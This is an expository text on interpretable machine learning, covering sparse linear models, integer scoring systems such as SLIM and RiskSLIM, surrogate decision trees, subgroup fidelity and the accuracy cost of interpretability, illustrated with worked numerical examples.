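The number of nonzero weights is called the L0 norm, written ‖w‖₀. It is not a true norm, because doubling all the weights would double a true norm but leaves this count unchanged. The count also doesn't depend on how large or how round the weights are. The weights 3 and −2 give a count of two, and so do 0.0371 and −482.6, although few people could use the second pair without a calculator.

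There are 1,140 ways to choose 3 features from 20, and about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 10 from 200. Each choice also allows infinitely many weights, so one cannot measure the size of the class by counting the ways to write a classifier, as one can for trees. Learning theory uses the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on k fixed features, the VC dimension is k + 1. If the learner may also choose the k features from p candidates, it is on the order of k log p.

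The logarithm comes from the choice of features. Ten inputs have 1,024 possible labellings. With 1,024 yes-or-no features, each could match a different labelling, so classifiers with a single nonzero weight could produce all of them. The number of training cases needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, so going from a thousand candidate features to a million only about doubles that number, as does doubling k.

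### The L0 limit and the L1 penalty

The direct way to learn a sparse linear model is to minimise the average loss on the sample subject to ‖w‖₀ ≤ k. This problem is NP-hard, so for decades most people have used the lasso, which minimises

average loss + λ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₚ|).

The L1 penalty is λ times the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights. It produces zeros because it rises at the rate λ as soon as a weight leaves zero. If moving a feature's weight away from zero would reduce the loss at a rate below λ, the weight stays at zero. With the usual smooth losses the problem is convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum, and computers solve it quickly even with many thousands of features.

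If the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, an L0 limit and the lasso rank them in the same order. Suppose the best weights under squared error are 3, 2 and 0.5. An L0 limit of 2 keeps the 3 and the 2 and drops the 0.5. The lasso with λ = 1 (and half the mean squared error as the loss) moves every weight towards zero by 1, stopping at zero, so it keeps the same two features but with weights of 2 and 1. Refitting on those two features without the penalty would restore their weights to 3 and 2.

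Refitting does not help if the lasso has selected the wrong features. In *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, Ustun and Rudin (2014) point out that an L1 penalty is guaranteed to find the sparsest correct solution only under conditions that real data rarely meet. Roughly, the irrelevant features must not be too predictable from the relevant ones.

Two correlated features are enough to cause a failure. Let x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.92, and let the quantity to predict be y = 2.5x₁ − 2.5x₂. A third feature, x₃, is a noisy measurement of y and has a correlation of 0.8 with it. All four variables have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With an L0 limit of 2, the best model uses x₁ and x₂ and makes no errors. The lasso, with the same loss as before, gives:

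- no features if λ is above 0.8;
- x₃ alone, with weight 0.8 − λ, if λ is between about 0.086 and 0.8;
- all three features if λ is positive but below 0.086.

No value of λ selects x₁ and x₂ alone. Because these two features are nearly the same, a model must multiply their small difference by a large factor, which takes a total absolute weight of 5, whereas x₃ gives a fairly good fit with a weight below 1. If the label is yes whenever y is positive and the variables are normally distributed, x₃ alone gives the right label about 80% of the time, while x₁ and x₂ together always do.

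### Scoring systems

Neither L0 nor L1 regularization makes the weights round numbers. Doctors have long preferred scoring systems, in which each item adds or subtracts a small whole number of points. CHADS₂, a score for stroke risk, gives one point each for heart failure, hypertension, diabetes and an age of at least 75, and two for an earlier stroke. A panel of experts chose these points without fitting them to data. Other scores have been made by rounding the weights of a fitted model, which can reduce its accuracy.

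Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2013), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification*, introduced SLIM, a method that learns the whole-number points directly. It minimises

share of training cases misclassified + C₀ · ‖w‖₀ + ε · (sum of absolute weights),

where each weight must come from a fixed set, such as the whole numbers from −10 to 10. C₀ does for features what GOSDT's penalty does for leaves. The constant ε is too small to affect accuracy or the number of features. Its only purpose is to break ties, so that SLIM returns x₁ + x₂ rather than the equivalent 2x₁ + 2x₂.

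SLIM turns this into an integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each training case has a variable that is 1 if the card misclassifies it, and each feature has one that is 1 if its weight is not zero. The constraints connect these variables to the weights. For example, a weight must lie between −10 times and 10 times its feature's variable, so setting the variable to 0 forces the weight to 0. A commercial solver then searches by branch and bound.

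One SLIM card for breast biopsies adds the grades, each from 1 to 10, for clump thickness, cell uniformity and bare nuclei, and predicts cancer if the total is above 10. It misclassified 2.2% of held-out cases, against 3.7% for a lasso model with six fractional weights. The card is clearly easier to use, but there were only about 137 held-out cases, so the difference is two cases, which is too few to show that the card is more accurate.

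Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, built a card for sleep apnoea from 1,922 patient records with 33 yes-or-no features. Doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital wanted at most five features, a false alarm rate of at most 20%, and weights whose signs agreed with known risk factors. SLIM produced this card, which predicts sleep apnoea if the total is above 1:

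| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | 2 |
| Female | −6 |

In cross-validation, which tests a method on cases left out of training, SLIM's cards detected 61.4% of patients with sleep apnoea and gave false alarms for 20.9% of those without it. The best lasso models that met the doctors' requirements detected 29.3% and gave false alarms for 8.6%. Because the false alarm rates differ so much, the detection rates alone overstate SLIM's advantage, but Ustun and Rudin found that SLIM also detected more patients at equal false alarm rates. A linear model with 30 fractional weights detected 66.0% with about as many false alarms as SLIM.

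The doctors also put the card into words. For women, their rule predicts sleep apnoea if body mass index is at least 40 and the patient either is at least 60 years old or has hypertension. The card sometimes differs from this rule. A woman of 65 with hypertension and a normal weight scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so the card predicts sleep apnoea and the verbal rule does not. People who had worked closely on the model misdescribed it, even though it uses only five small whole numbers.

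Whole-number weights also make the class finite, which allows a simple guarantee. Ustun, Tracà and Rudin show that with probability at least 1 − δ, no classifier in a finite set of M has a risk more than

√((ln(M + 1) + ln(1/δ)) / 2N)

above its error rate on N training cases. There are about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ possible cards with up to five of the 33 features, weights from −10 to 10 and 201 possible thresholds. With 1,922 records and δ = 0.05, the bound is just under 10 percentage points. The observed gaps were much smaller, at about one point each for the detection and false alarm rates.

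### From yes or no to a risk

Many users want a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) introduced RiskSLIM, which converts the total score s into a risk of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). It minimises the logistic loss instead of the number of errors. This loss is large when the model gives a low probability to what actually happened. Because the loss is curved, RiskSLIM approximates it from below with flat planes and adds more where the approximation is poor. Earlier algorithms of this type solved a complete integer program after adding each plane, and each program took longer to solve than the last. On a test problem with 20 features, such an algorithm stalled at its 86th step. RiskSLIM adds the planes during a single branch-and-bound search, and found the best card in just under four hours.

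Ustun and Rudin compared five-feature cards on six datasets, with 20 minutes for each search. RiskSLIM proved its card optimal on two. On the other four, its lower bound was between 3.5% and 27.8% below the best objective value found. Its main advantage over simple rounding was more accurate probabilities. In predicting whether released prisoners would be arrested again, a simple card that gave every selected feature one point up or down had a 0.698 chance of ranking a random person who was rearrested above one who was not, compared with 0.699 for RiskSLIM's card. But the simple card's predicted risks differed from the observed rates by 21.8 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 for RiskSLIM's.

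A proof of optimality also helps diagnose a poor result. If the best possible card under a hospital's restrictions performs badly on the training data, the restrictions are the cause. Without a proof, the search might have missed a better card.

FasterRisk (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives up the proof for speed. It adds features one at a time, keeping the ten best partial models at each step. It then swaps single features to collect other good models, multiplies the weights by various constants and rounds them. Plain rounding would turn the weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Tripling them first gives 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0, which keeps most of the differences, and dividing the total by 3 before converting it to a risk restores the scale. FasterRisk finished within minutes on datasets where RiskSLIM exceeded a 15-minute limit with more than one or two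 features, and its cards were generally at least as accurate.

FasterRisk's search assumes that a good model with k features contains a good model with k − 1. The pair x₁ and x₂ above violates this assumption, because each has an absolute correlation of only 0.2 with y. If ten other features predicted y better individually, FasterRisk would discard both at the first step and could miss the perfect pair. Greedy tree learning fails in the same way when two features are useful only together.

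### Proving that a sparse model is optimal

Recent work has made exact search practical for much larger problems if the weights need not be whole numbers. The search branches on whether to include each feature. It computes a lower bound by allowing features to be partly included, with shares between 0 and 1 that add up to at most k. The objective includes a small penalty on squared weights, and the relaxed problem divides each feature's penalty by its share, so a half-included feature incurs twice the usual penalty. This raises the lower bound, so the search can discard more branches.

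*Scalable First-order Method for Certifying Optimal k-Sparse GLMs* (Liu, Shafiee and Lodi, 2025) presents a fast way to compute these bounds without a general-purpose solver, and *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* (Liu, Lodi and Shafiee, 2026) makes the computation converge faster. Both methods handle one branch at a time. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (Liu and Lodi, 2026) describes how to process many branches together on a graphics processor.

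One set of tests used artificial data with a feature correlation of 0.9, which usually makes proofs slow because many feature sets are almost equally good. With a limit of ten features out of about 16,000, the program found the best logistic model and proved it optimal in 101 seconds. Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, still had an optimality gap of 33% after three hours. The hardest case had only 500 features and 500 training cases, and took 72 minutes and 3.8 million branches. On a real dataset with 89,989 features and a limit of 45, the program finished in 37 minutes. Gurobi had a gap of only 0.17% after three hours, so its model can hardly have been much worse.

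Liu and Lodi's program can also list every feature set whose best model is within a stated margin of the optimum. If there are many such sets, small chance variations in the sample may have determined which features the optimal model uses.

### What a weight means

Räz valued the uniform effect of each feature in a linear model, which is its effect on the score when all other features stay the same. People often also read the weight as a description of what the feature does or how much it matters. Whether these readings are right depends on data that do not appear in the formula.

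Sometimes the other features cannot stay the same when one changes. On the sleep apnoea card, a body mass index of 40 or over adds 2 points to the 2 already given for 30 or over, so going from 29 to 41 adds 4 points. Readers can see this connection from the card's labels, but they usually can't see correlations between features.

Adding a correlated feature can reverse the sign of a weight, as in Lipton's flu example. Suppose people's ability to repay a loan is 2 × income − debt, where income and debt are standardized and have a correlation of 0.9 because banks lend more to the rich. A linear model with debt as its only feature gives it a weight of +0.8, since people with large debts tend to have large incomes. Once the model includes income, the weight on debt becomes −1. Both weights are correct, the first for people in general and the second for people with equal incomes.

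Ustun and colleagues observe that the signs of weights often conflict with experts' intuitions for this reason, and SLIM lets users fix the signs in advance. If the bank's data did not include income, a rule that debt may never earn positive points would force debt's weight to zero, and the model would lose information about who repays. Fixing the signs makes a card easier to believe, but those signs are then no longer evidence from the data.

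A weight of zero is just as easy to misread. FasterRisk produced two cards for judging breast lesions from the same mammogram data, and the cards ranked new cases almost equally well. One subtracts 2 points for an oval shape, while the other gives oval shapes a weight of zero and adds a point if the patient is 45 or older. Someone who saw only the second card might wrongly conclude that an oval shape has no bearing on cancer.

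Suppressor variables are a more extreme case. A suppressor carries no information about the label by itself but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. In an example from *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model can predict better by correcting for age. If normal blood pressure rises with age, the model gives age a negative weight, and a reader might conclude that the disease is rarer among old people.

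*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) reduces the problem to two features, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal and d is unrelated noise. The difference x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly, with weights of 1 and −1, although x₂ contains only noise. A feature like x₂, called a suppressor, can even have the larger weight. In the more general version in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), x₂ may record the noise on a different scale. If x₂ is only a tenth of d, its weight must be −10. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that even the best possible classifier gives the suppressor a nonzero weight, so better training would not remove such weights.

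The 2021 paper concludes that such examples refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret. A defender of linear models can reply that the weights still describe the function accurately, even if they are a poor guide to how the features relate to the label in the world. Age does lower the score when blood pressure stays fixed, and anyone who knows the weights can predict the output correctly. The objection also assumes that a feature is important only if it is statistically associated with the label. If importance instead means how much accuracy the model would lose without the feature, the suppressor is important.

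The reply is sound for someone who wants to check a decision or work out how it would change, but it does not help someone who reads the card as a list of risk factors. The doctors in the sleep apnoea project did something similar when they judged the models by whether known risk factors had large weights.

The scale of the features causes difficulties even for a reader who cares only about the function. A weight of 0.05 per centimetre of height is the same as a weight of 5 per metre. Changing the unit leaves the L0 norm alone but changes the L1 penalty, so the lasso may select a feature in one unit and drop it in another. Ustun, Tracà and Rudin give the example of a rule that predicts violent crime in a neighbourhood if

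0.0001 × residents − 3 × parks + 60 × thefts last year > 0.

The weight on residents is small, but 100,000 more residents add 10 points, more than three parks take away. A reader must know how much each feature varies between neighbourhoods to tell which one most influences the rule's decisions. Practitioners often divide each feature by its standard deviation before training, which makes the weights easier to compare but makes their values depend on the population. Yes-or-no features have no units to choose, but their frequency still matters. An item worth 5 points affects few decisions if it applies to one patient in a thousand.

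## Classifiers that a simple model can approximate

Under the loosest of the usual definitions, a classifier is interpretable if a small decision tree or a sparse linear model approximates it closely enough.

### The definition and its three settings

Let G be a simple class, such as the trees of depth at most 3, and let ε be a tolerance. A classifier h counts as interpretable if some g in G satisfies

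P[g(x) ≠ h(x)] ≤ ε, with x drawn from the data distribution.

The simple model g is a surrogate for h, and its fidelity is the share of cases on which the two agree. Fidelity doesn't depend on the true labels, so anyone who can run h can estimate it on unlabelled cases. If a surrogate agrees with h on all of 300 fresh cases, its fidelity is above 99% with 95% confidence.

Enlarging G or ε can only admit more classifiers. If ε = 0 and every input can occur, h must compute the same function as some member of G, but it can be written in any form. The tree with 19 tests for "at least three of five" then counts as interpretable if G contains the linear classifiers with five nonzero weights. If ε = 0.5, every classifier counts if G contains "always yes" and "always no", because one of these agrees with h at least half the time. A much smaller ε can be nearly as permissive. If h detects a rare disease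 and outputs yes for 3% of patients, "always no" is a surrogate with 97% fidelity, but it gives no information about which patients h selects.

How well a simple model can approximate a classifier depends as much on the distribution of inputs as on the classifier. If all inputs are equally likely, no tree of depth 4 does better than chance on the parity of five features. But if the fifth feature is always false, that parity equals the parity of the other four, which a tree of depth 4 can compute exactly.

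### How much accuracy the complex model can add

Whenever g mislabels a case, either h mislabels it too or the two disagree. Therefore

R(g) ≤ R(h) + P[g(x) ≠ h(x)] ≤ R(h) + ε.

This holds for every h in the wider class, so the best classifier in that class can beat the best member of G by at most ε. If the best tree of depth 3 has a risk of 10% and ε is 0.02, every classifier with a depth-3 tree as its surrogate has a risk of at least 8%.

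With two labels, one can also calculate the difference exactly, because exactly one of g and h is right when they disagree. Let δ be the share of cases on which they disagree, and a the share of those disagreements in which h is right. Then

R(g) − R(h) = δa − δ(1 − a) = δ(2a − 1).

The surrogate is less accurate than h by the full δ only if h is right every time the two disagree. If h is right in half of the disagreements, they are equally accurate, and if h is right in fewer than half, the surrogate is more accurate.

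The limit of ε applies to the best member of G, and a surrogate trained to imitate h may be worse than that member. Suppose h has a risk of 3%, and the surrogate disagrees with it on 5% of cases and is wrong each time. The surrogate's risk is then 8%, and a simple model trained on the true labels might well do better. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied neural networks that predict numbers and found that some surrogates imitated the network closely but lost the accuracy it had gained over simpler models. In several cases, they did worse than linear models fitted directly to the data. A poor surrogate is therefore weak evidence that simple models perform badly on a task.

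### Growing a surrogate tree

The easiest way to make a surrogate tree is to replace the labels in the training data with the complex model's predictions and run an ordinary tree learner. The documentation of *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying explanations, uses this method to approximate a neural network with a tree of depth 3. Exact search methods for trees also work here. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that a solver given the model's outputs in place of the true labels finds the best trade-off between fidelity and size.

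Both approaches run short of data in the lower part of the tree. With 1,000 training cases, a node four levels down has about 60 on average. But someone who can run the model can create new inputs and label them with it. Craven and Shavlik used this idea in their 1995 program TREPAN, described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*.

TREPAN starts with a single leaf and repeatedly splits the leaf where a split could most increase the tree's fidelity to the network. It estimates this potential gain by multiplying the share of cases that reach the leaf by the share of those cases on which the tree and network disagree. To choose a test, it gathers at least 1,000 cases that satisfy all the earlier tests on the path, using training cases first and then artificial ones, and has the network label them. It picks the single test that best separates the labels and tries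 to improve it by adding conditions, which can produce tests such as "at least two of these three". It stops splitting a node when the network's labels indicate, with high confidence, that nearly all cases there have the same label.

Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 tests and compared them with the networks and with C4.5 trees trained on the true labels.

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
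|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

On the promoter task, the tree disagreed with the network on 14.3% of cases but was only 3 percentage points less accurate. By the formula above, the network was right in about 60% of these disagreements. On the other tasks, it was right in 67% to 73% of disagreements.

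TREPAN's trees were also more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They were more accurate than those of a third method, which used the same kind of "at least m of n" test but learned from the true labels, so the richer tests cannot fully explain the improvement. A complex model can thus be useful for training a simpler one even if the complex model is never deployed.

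TREPAN draws each feature of an artificial case separately, so it may waste queries on combinations that never occur, such as a newborn with a driving licence. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, instead fit a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the training inputs, which preserves some of the relationships between features. For each node, they draw new inputs from the part of this mixture that satisfies the tests above the node. They prove that with enough queries, the result converges to the tree that greedy splitting would produce from unlimited data. This removes the errors due to small samples but not those due to greedy splitting.

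In one set of comparisons, their trees had higher fidelity than CART's on all 12 problems. The F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.900 against 0.818 for a model of prostate cancer and 0.957 against 0.945 for one of breast cancer. They also extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model and compared them node by node. On average, 52% of the nodes matched with 2,000 queries per split, and 67% matched with 20,000. The figures for an older method that also generates new inputs were 22% and 25%. Even with the better method, two analysts who query the same model can get noticeably different trees.

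Recent work applies the technique to new kinds of model. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) trains a shallow tree on the predictions of a network that classifies the nodes of a graph, then merges the leaves for each label into one logical rule. *Active Feature Acquisition for Cost-Efficient Temporal Prediction with Reduced Participant Burden* (2026) converts a network that decides which questions to ask study participants into one shallow tree for each round of questions. Researchers can print these trees in the study's protocol, amend them and follow them by hand.

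Some models, such as random forests (sets of decision trees that vote), have exact surrogates. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to convert any forest into the smallest single tree that gives the same answer on every input. That tree may still be far too large to read. Vidal and Schiffer also proved that deciding whether a given tree and forest are equivalent is NP-hard. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) describes an attack that reconstructs a random forest's function perfectly from queries alone.

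### Which classifiers have shallow surrogates

No extraction method can succeed if every shallow tree is a poor imitation of the model. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask when a good one exists. They take a classifier h and a set of permitted tests, and call h:

- approximable if, for every data distribution and every ε above zero, some finite tree of permitted tests disagrees with h on at most a share ε of cases;
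- interpretable if, in addition, some function of ε limits the depth such a tree needs, whatever the distribution, once ε is small enough for that distribution;
- uniformly interpretable if the limit holds for every ε and every distribution at once.

Bressan and colleagues prove that if the permitted tests have a finite VC dimension, as thresholds and linear tests do, every classifier h falls into one of three cases. It is not approximable, it is approximable but not interpretable, or it is uniformly interpretable at constant depth, meaning that a single depth limit holds for every distribution and every ε. If the VC dimension is infinite, they show only that the depth needed for an interpretable h grows at most in proportion to log(1/ε). Whether it can always be constant is an open question.

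The main example is a ball, which in two dimensions is a disc. Let h output yes for points within distance 1 of the centre. If the only permitted tests are vertical lines, every tree gives the same answer for two points on the same vertical line, even when one is inside the disc and the other is outside. If those two points are equally likely and no others occur, every tree is wrong half the time, so h is not approximable.

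If the tests can be lines in any direction, a tree can cut the plane into enough pieces to approximate the disc as closely as desired under any given distribution. But it needs more pieces when more of the cases lie close to the disc's edge. No single depth is enough for all distributions, so the disc is approximable but not interpretable.

Suppose that no cases fall in a ring just outside the disc, between distances 1 and 1 + μ. Any polygon that encloses the disc and stays within the ring then classifies every case correctly. A regular octagon is enough for μ = 0.1, and a 23-sided polygon is enough for μ = 0.01. A tree can find the relevant side by repeated halving, using lines through the centre, so it needs a depth of only 4 for the octagon and 6 for the 23-sided polygon. With this margin, the disc is uniformly interpretable. The same is true of balls in higher dimensions, but for a fixed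 margin the number of sides grows exponentially with the dimension.

The proof depends on whether shallow trees can always do somewhat better than a coin toss. Suppose that under every distribution, some tree of depth d agrees with h on at least 60% of cases. Then, for any finite set of cases, the majority vote of some collection of these trees agrees with h on all of them, and the size of the collection does not depend on ε. Attaching a copy of the second tree to each leaf of the first, then copies of the third, and so on, gives a single tree that computes the majority vote. If no such d exists, then for each depth there is a distribution on which no tree of that depth reaches 60% agreement. Mixing these distributions in suitable proportions gives one distribution on which the necessary depth outgrows any proposed limit.

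Constant depth need not mean shallow. In a related theorem, if trees of depth d always agree with h on at least a share ½ + γ of cases, then some tree of depth about

(d / 2γ²) · ln(1 / 2ε)

has an error of at most ε. For d = 3, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this is about 345. A much shallower tree may exist, but the theorem doesn't promise one. With 20 yes-or-no features, every classifier is uniformly interpretable at depth 20, because a tree can simply test all of them. This includes the parity of the 20 features, whose tree has more than a million leaves.

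The theory also does not cover how to find the tree, or how many queries and how much computation time this takes. Constant depth does not mean that one tree works for every distribution and every ε. The theory is most useful in practice when h falls into one of the first two cases, because it then rules out a depth limit that works everywhere. Even then, a shallow tree may approximate h well on the population that a particular hospital or bank serves.

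### Where the disagreements fall

Fidelity is an average over all inputs, so it can be high even when the surrogate disagrees with the classifier on every member of a small group. Suppose a bank has 10,000 loan applicants, of whom 300 are recent immigrants without a credit record. Its classifier refuses anyone who has missed a payment and anyone without a record. The surrogate is a tree with one test, which refuses applicants with a missed payment and approves the rest. The immigrants have no missed payments on record, so the surrogate approves all 300, while the bank's classifier refuses them all for lacking a record. The two agree on the other 9,700 applicants, so the surrogate's fidelity is 97% overall but zero for the immigrants.

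If the bank approves 80% of its other applicants, an auditor who relied on the surrogate would conclude that the approval rate is 20 points higher for immigrants, when it is actually 80 points lower. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the surrogate's error on each applicant is its output minus the model's. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* that a surrogate's error about the gap in approval rates equals the difference between the two groups' average errors. Here the averages are 1 for immigrants and 0 for everyone else, so the surrogate is wrong about the gap by 100 points.

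A second test, for whether the applicant has a credit record, would make the surrogate perfect. But this test adds a leaf and corrects only 3% of cases, so a learner with a penalty above 0.03 per leaf will leave it out. A size penalty tends to remove rules that affect only small groups.

Overall fidelity gives only a weak guarantee for a group. If the group makes up a share p of the population, the surrogate may disagree with the model on as much as ε/p of the group. Guaranteeing 90% fidelity for a group that makes up 3% of the population would require an overall fidelity of 99.7%. Measuring fidelity within each group is easier, although a random test sample of 300 would contain only about nine of the immigrants.

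Balagopalan and colleagues measured such differences for real models that predict income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. When a small tree imitated a neural network, fidelity for the worst-served group was about 1 point below average on three of the datasets. On the bar exam data, which had five racial groups, it was 11.5 points below. The worst-served group was not always the smallest, and training the surrogate on equal numbers from each group did not reliably help. Retraining the bar exam network to treat the groups more equally reduced the differences in fidelity but did not remove them. The tree then agreed with the network on 96.9% of cases, and agreement differed between groups by only 0.8 points on average. But a measure of how well the tree's scores separated the network's predicted passes from its predicted fails still differed by 7 points.

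The same weakness appears when the population changes. If the bank opens a branch where 30% of applicants are immigrants without a credit record, the surrogate's fidelity there is 70%, even though neither classifier has changed. In general, if no kind of case becomes more than k times as common, the rate of disagreement grows by at most a factor of k. This limit does not apply if the new population includes cases that never occurred in the old one.

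*From Counterfactuals to Trees* measures fidelity both on test data and on inputs spread evenly over the input space. The second measure covers more of the model's behaviour, but most of those inputs may never arise. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that one surrogate for the whole population can hide differences between subgroups, and recommends marking the regions where the surrogate is unreliable. Another response is to fit a separate surrogate around each input.

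### Same answers, different features

A surrogate can agree with the model on every case and still use different features. Suppose that everyone in a town who belongs to an ethnic minority lives in one postcode, and nobody else does. A surrogate that uses only ethnicity then perfectly matches a model that uses only whether someone lives in that postcode, until someone moves into or out of it.

A linear model fitted to the outputs of a nonlinear one can give weight to race only because race helps it approximate a curve it cannot represent. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks this may have happened when the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that it depended on race even after allowing for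 age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of the same dependence. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

Anyone who can run the model can answer such a question by changing one feature, keeping the others fixed and seeing whether the output changes. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) used a similar test on eleven large language models to find out whether an open model can stand in for a closed one. It compared the models' confidence in their answers to yes-or-no questions about a text, and how that confidence changed when single sentences were deleted. For a typical pair, one model's confidence accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, but the effects of the deletions on one model accounted for only 45% of the variation in their effects on the other.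 These surrogates are as complex as the models they stand in for, so the study is only indirect evidence about small trees, but it shows that models can agree more closely on answers than on what drives those answers.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) looks for simple rules that reproduce what large pretrained networks do with tables of data. It sets four conditions for a rule to count as a faithful surrogate. The rule's scores must correlate with the network's, its accuracy must be within 3 points of the network's, and its case-by-case agreement with the network must be well above chance. The rule must also still match the network after the researchers disable every internal component not named in the rule.

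The third condition requires a kappa of at least 0.8, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A surrogate for the disease detector that always answers "no" has a kappa of 0 and fails. The surrogate for the bank has a kappa of 0.91 and passes, so correcting for chance does not reveal the failure on immigrants.

### Whether to keep the complex model

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should deploy an interpretable model instead of explaining a complex one. An explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten, and if users cannot tell which ones, they cannot trust the explanation.

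Rudin also says that explanations "must be wrong", which is too strong, since exact surrogates for random forests exist. This hardly affects the conclusion, because anyone with an exact surrogate that people can read should use it instead of the original model. The risk bound strengthens the case, because a company that advertises a surrogate with 99% fidelity has shown that some simple model is at most one percentage point less accurate than its product. Rudin proposes a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well, or at least a duty to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The company's surrogate would be relevant evidence under either rule.

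Even a small ε may matter. In a screening programme for a million people, one percentage point is 10,000 errors. If the complex model has a risk of 1% and ε is 2%, the surrogate may make three times as many errors. A measured advantage is a good reason to keep the complex model, and measuring it requires true labels only for the cases on which the two disagree. However, the advantage comes entirely from those cases, so the surrogate cannot explain the decisions that justify keeping the complex model.

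A second reply is that surrogates are useful for audits. Auditors often have to examine a model they did not choose and cannot replace. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), Bastani, Kim and Bastani propose using extracted trees to check whether a model relies on prejudiced features and to learn why some models perform worse than others. They report that their tree for the diabetes model revealed a problem with cause and effect, which a physician confirmed. Rudin's objection does not rule out this use as long as the auditor tests each suspicion the tree raises on the model itself. A tree that raises no suspicions is much weaker evidence, because the bank's surrogate would have raised none about immigrants.

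*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) replies more broadly that scientists learn from simplified models they know to be partly false, and that an interpretable classifier is itself only an approximation of the world. Oh sees no difference in principle between accepting that approximation and accepting a surrogate's approximation of a classifier, as long as people state its limits and test what it suggests. In Oh's example, a study of pancreatic tissue, methods for explaining a neural network suggested that clusters of hormone-producing cells lie closer to fat cells in people with type 2 diabetes. The researchers then measured the distances and confirmed the pattern statistically.

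That is a good defence of explanations as a source of hypotheses, which is the use Oh has in mind. It is less convincing for decisions about individuals, because a bank can replace its classifier with the surrogate, whereas scientists cannot replace the world with their simplified model. Oh also concedes that the argument leaves open how accurate an explanation has to be.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes a harsher criticism, that such an explanation matches the model's actual reasoning only by chance. This is true of the features a surrogate tree uses but not of its outputs, because training selects the tree for its agreement with the model's outputs.

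One can also deploy both models and give each the cases it suits. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) does this with a large language model that reads problem reports and chooses how a system should recover. A program builds a printable decision tree from the language model's answers. Each rule starts short, and when a new answer contradicts it, the program adds a test on the first feature that distinguishes the new report from the earlier one. The tree handles a report only if the language model has confirmed the matching rule in more than one episode, and all other reports go to the language model. When the tree handles a report, its rule is the actual reason for the decision, but the language model's own decisions remain unexplained.

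## What the restriction costs in accuracy and computation

Many researchers assume that interpretable classifiers must be less accurate. Dziugaite and colleagues reproduce a chart from DARPA, the American military's research agency, that suggests an inherent trade-off between explainability and performance. The usual argument for a trade-off has three steps:

1. The interpretable classifiers, H_I, are a subset of the classifiers H that the learner could otherwise choose from.
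2. The best member of H_I therefore cannot have a lower risk than the best member of H.
3. Requiring interpretability therefore costs accuracy, or at best leaves it unchanged.

The first two steps are correct, but the third does not follow. A learner finds the member of its class that did best on the training sample, and this is usually not the best member overall, because some of its success on the sample may be luck.

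### Approximation and estimation error

The risk of a learned classifier ĥ is the sum of two parts:

R(ĥ) = (lowest risk in the class) + (R(ĥ) − lowest risk in the class).

The first part, the approximation error, depends on the class and the population but not on the sample. The second part, the estimation error, is the extra error from choosing a hypothesis using limited data. Moving from H to H_I can never reduce the approximation error, but it can reduce the estimation error by more than the approximation error grows.

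Suppose six yes-or-no features divide a bank's loan applicants into 64 equally common kinds. One feature is whether the applicant has a steady job. Of the 32 kinds with a job, 28 repay 70% of the time and four repay 30%. Of the 32 kinds without a job, 28 repay 30% of the time and four repay 70%. H contains every rule that assigns a label to each kind, and H_I contains only the rules that use no feature other than the job. The best rule in H predicts the more common outcome for each kind, and its risk is 30%. The best rule in H_I predicts that applicants with jobs will repay and others will not, and its risk is 7/8 × 30% + 1/8 × 70% = 35%.

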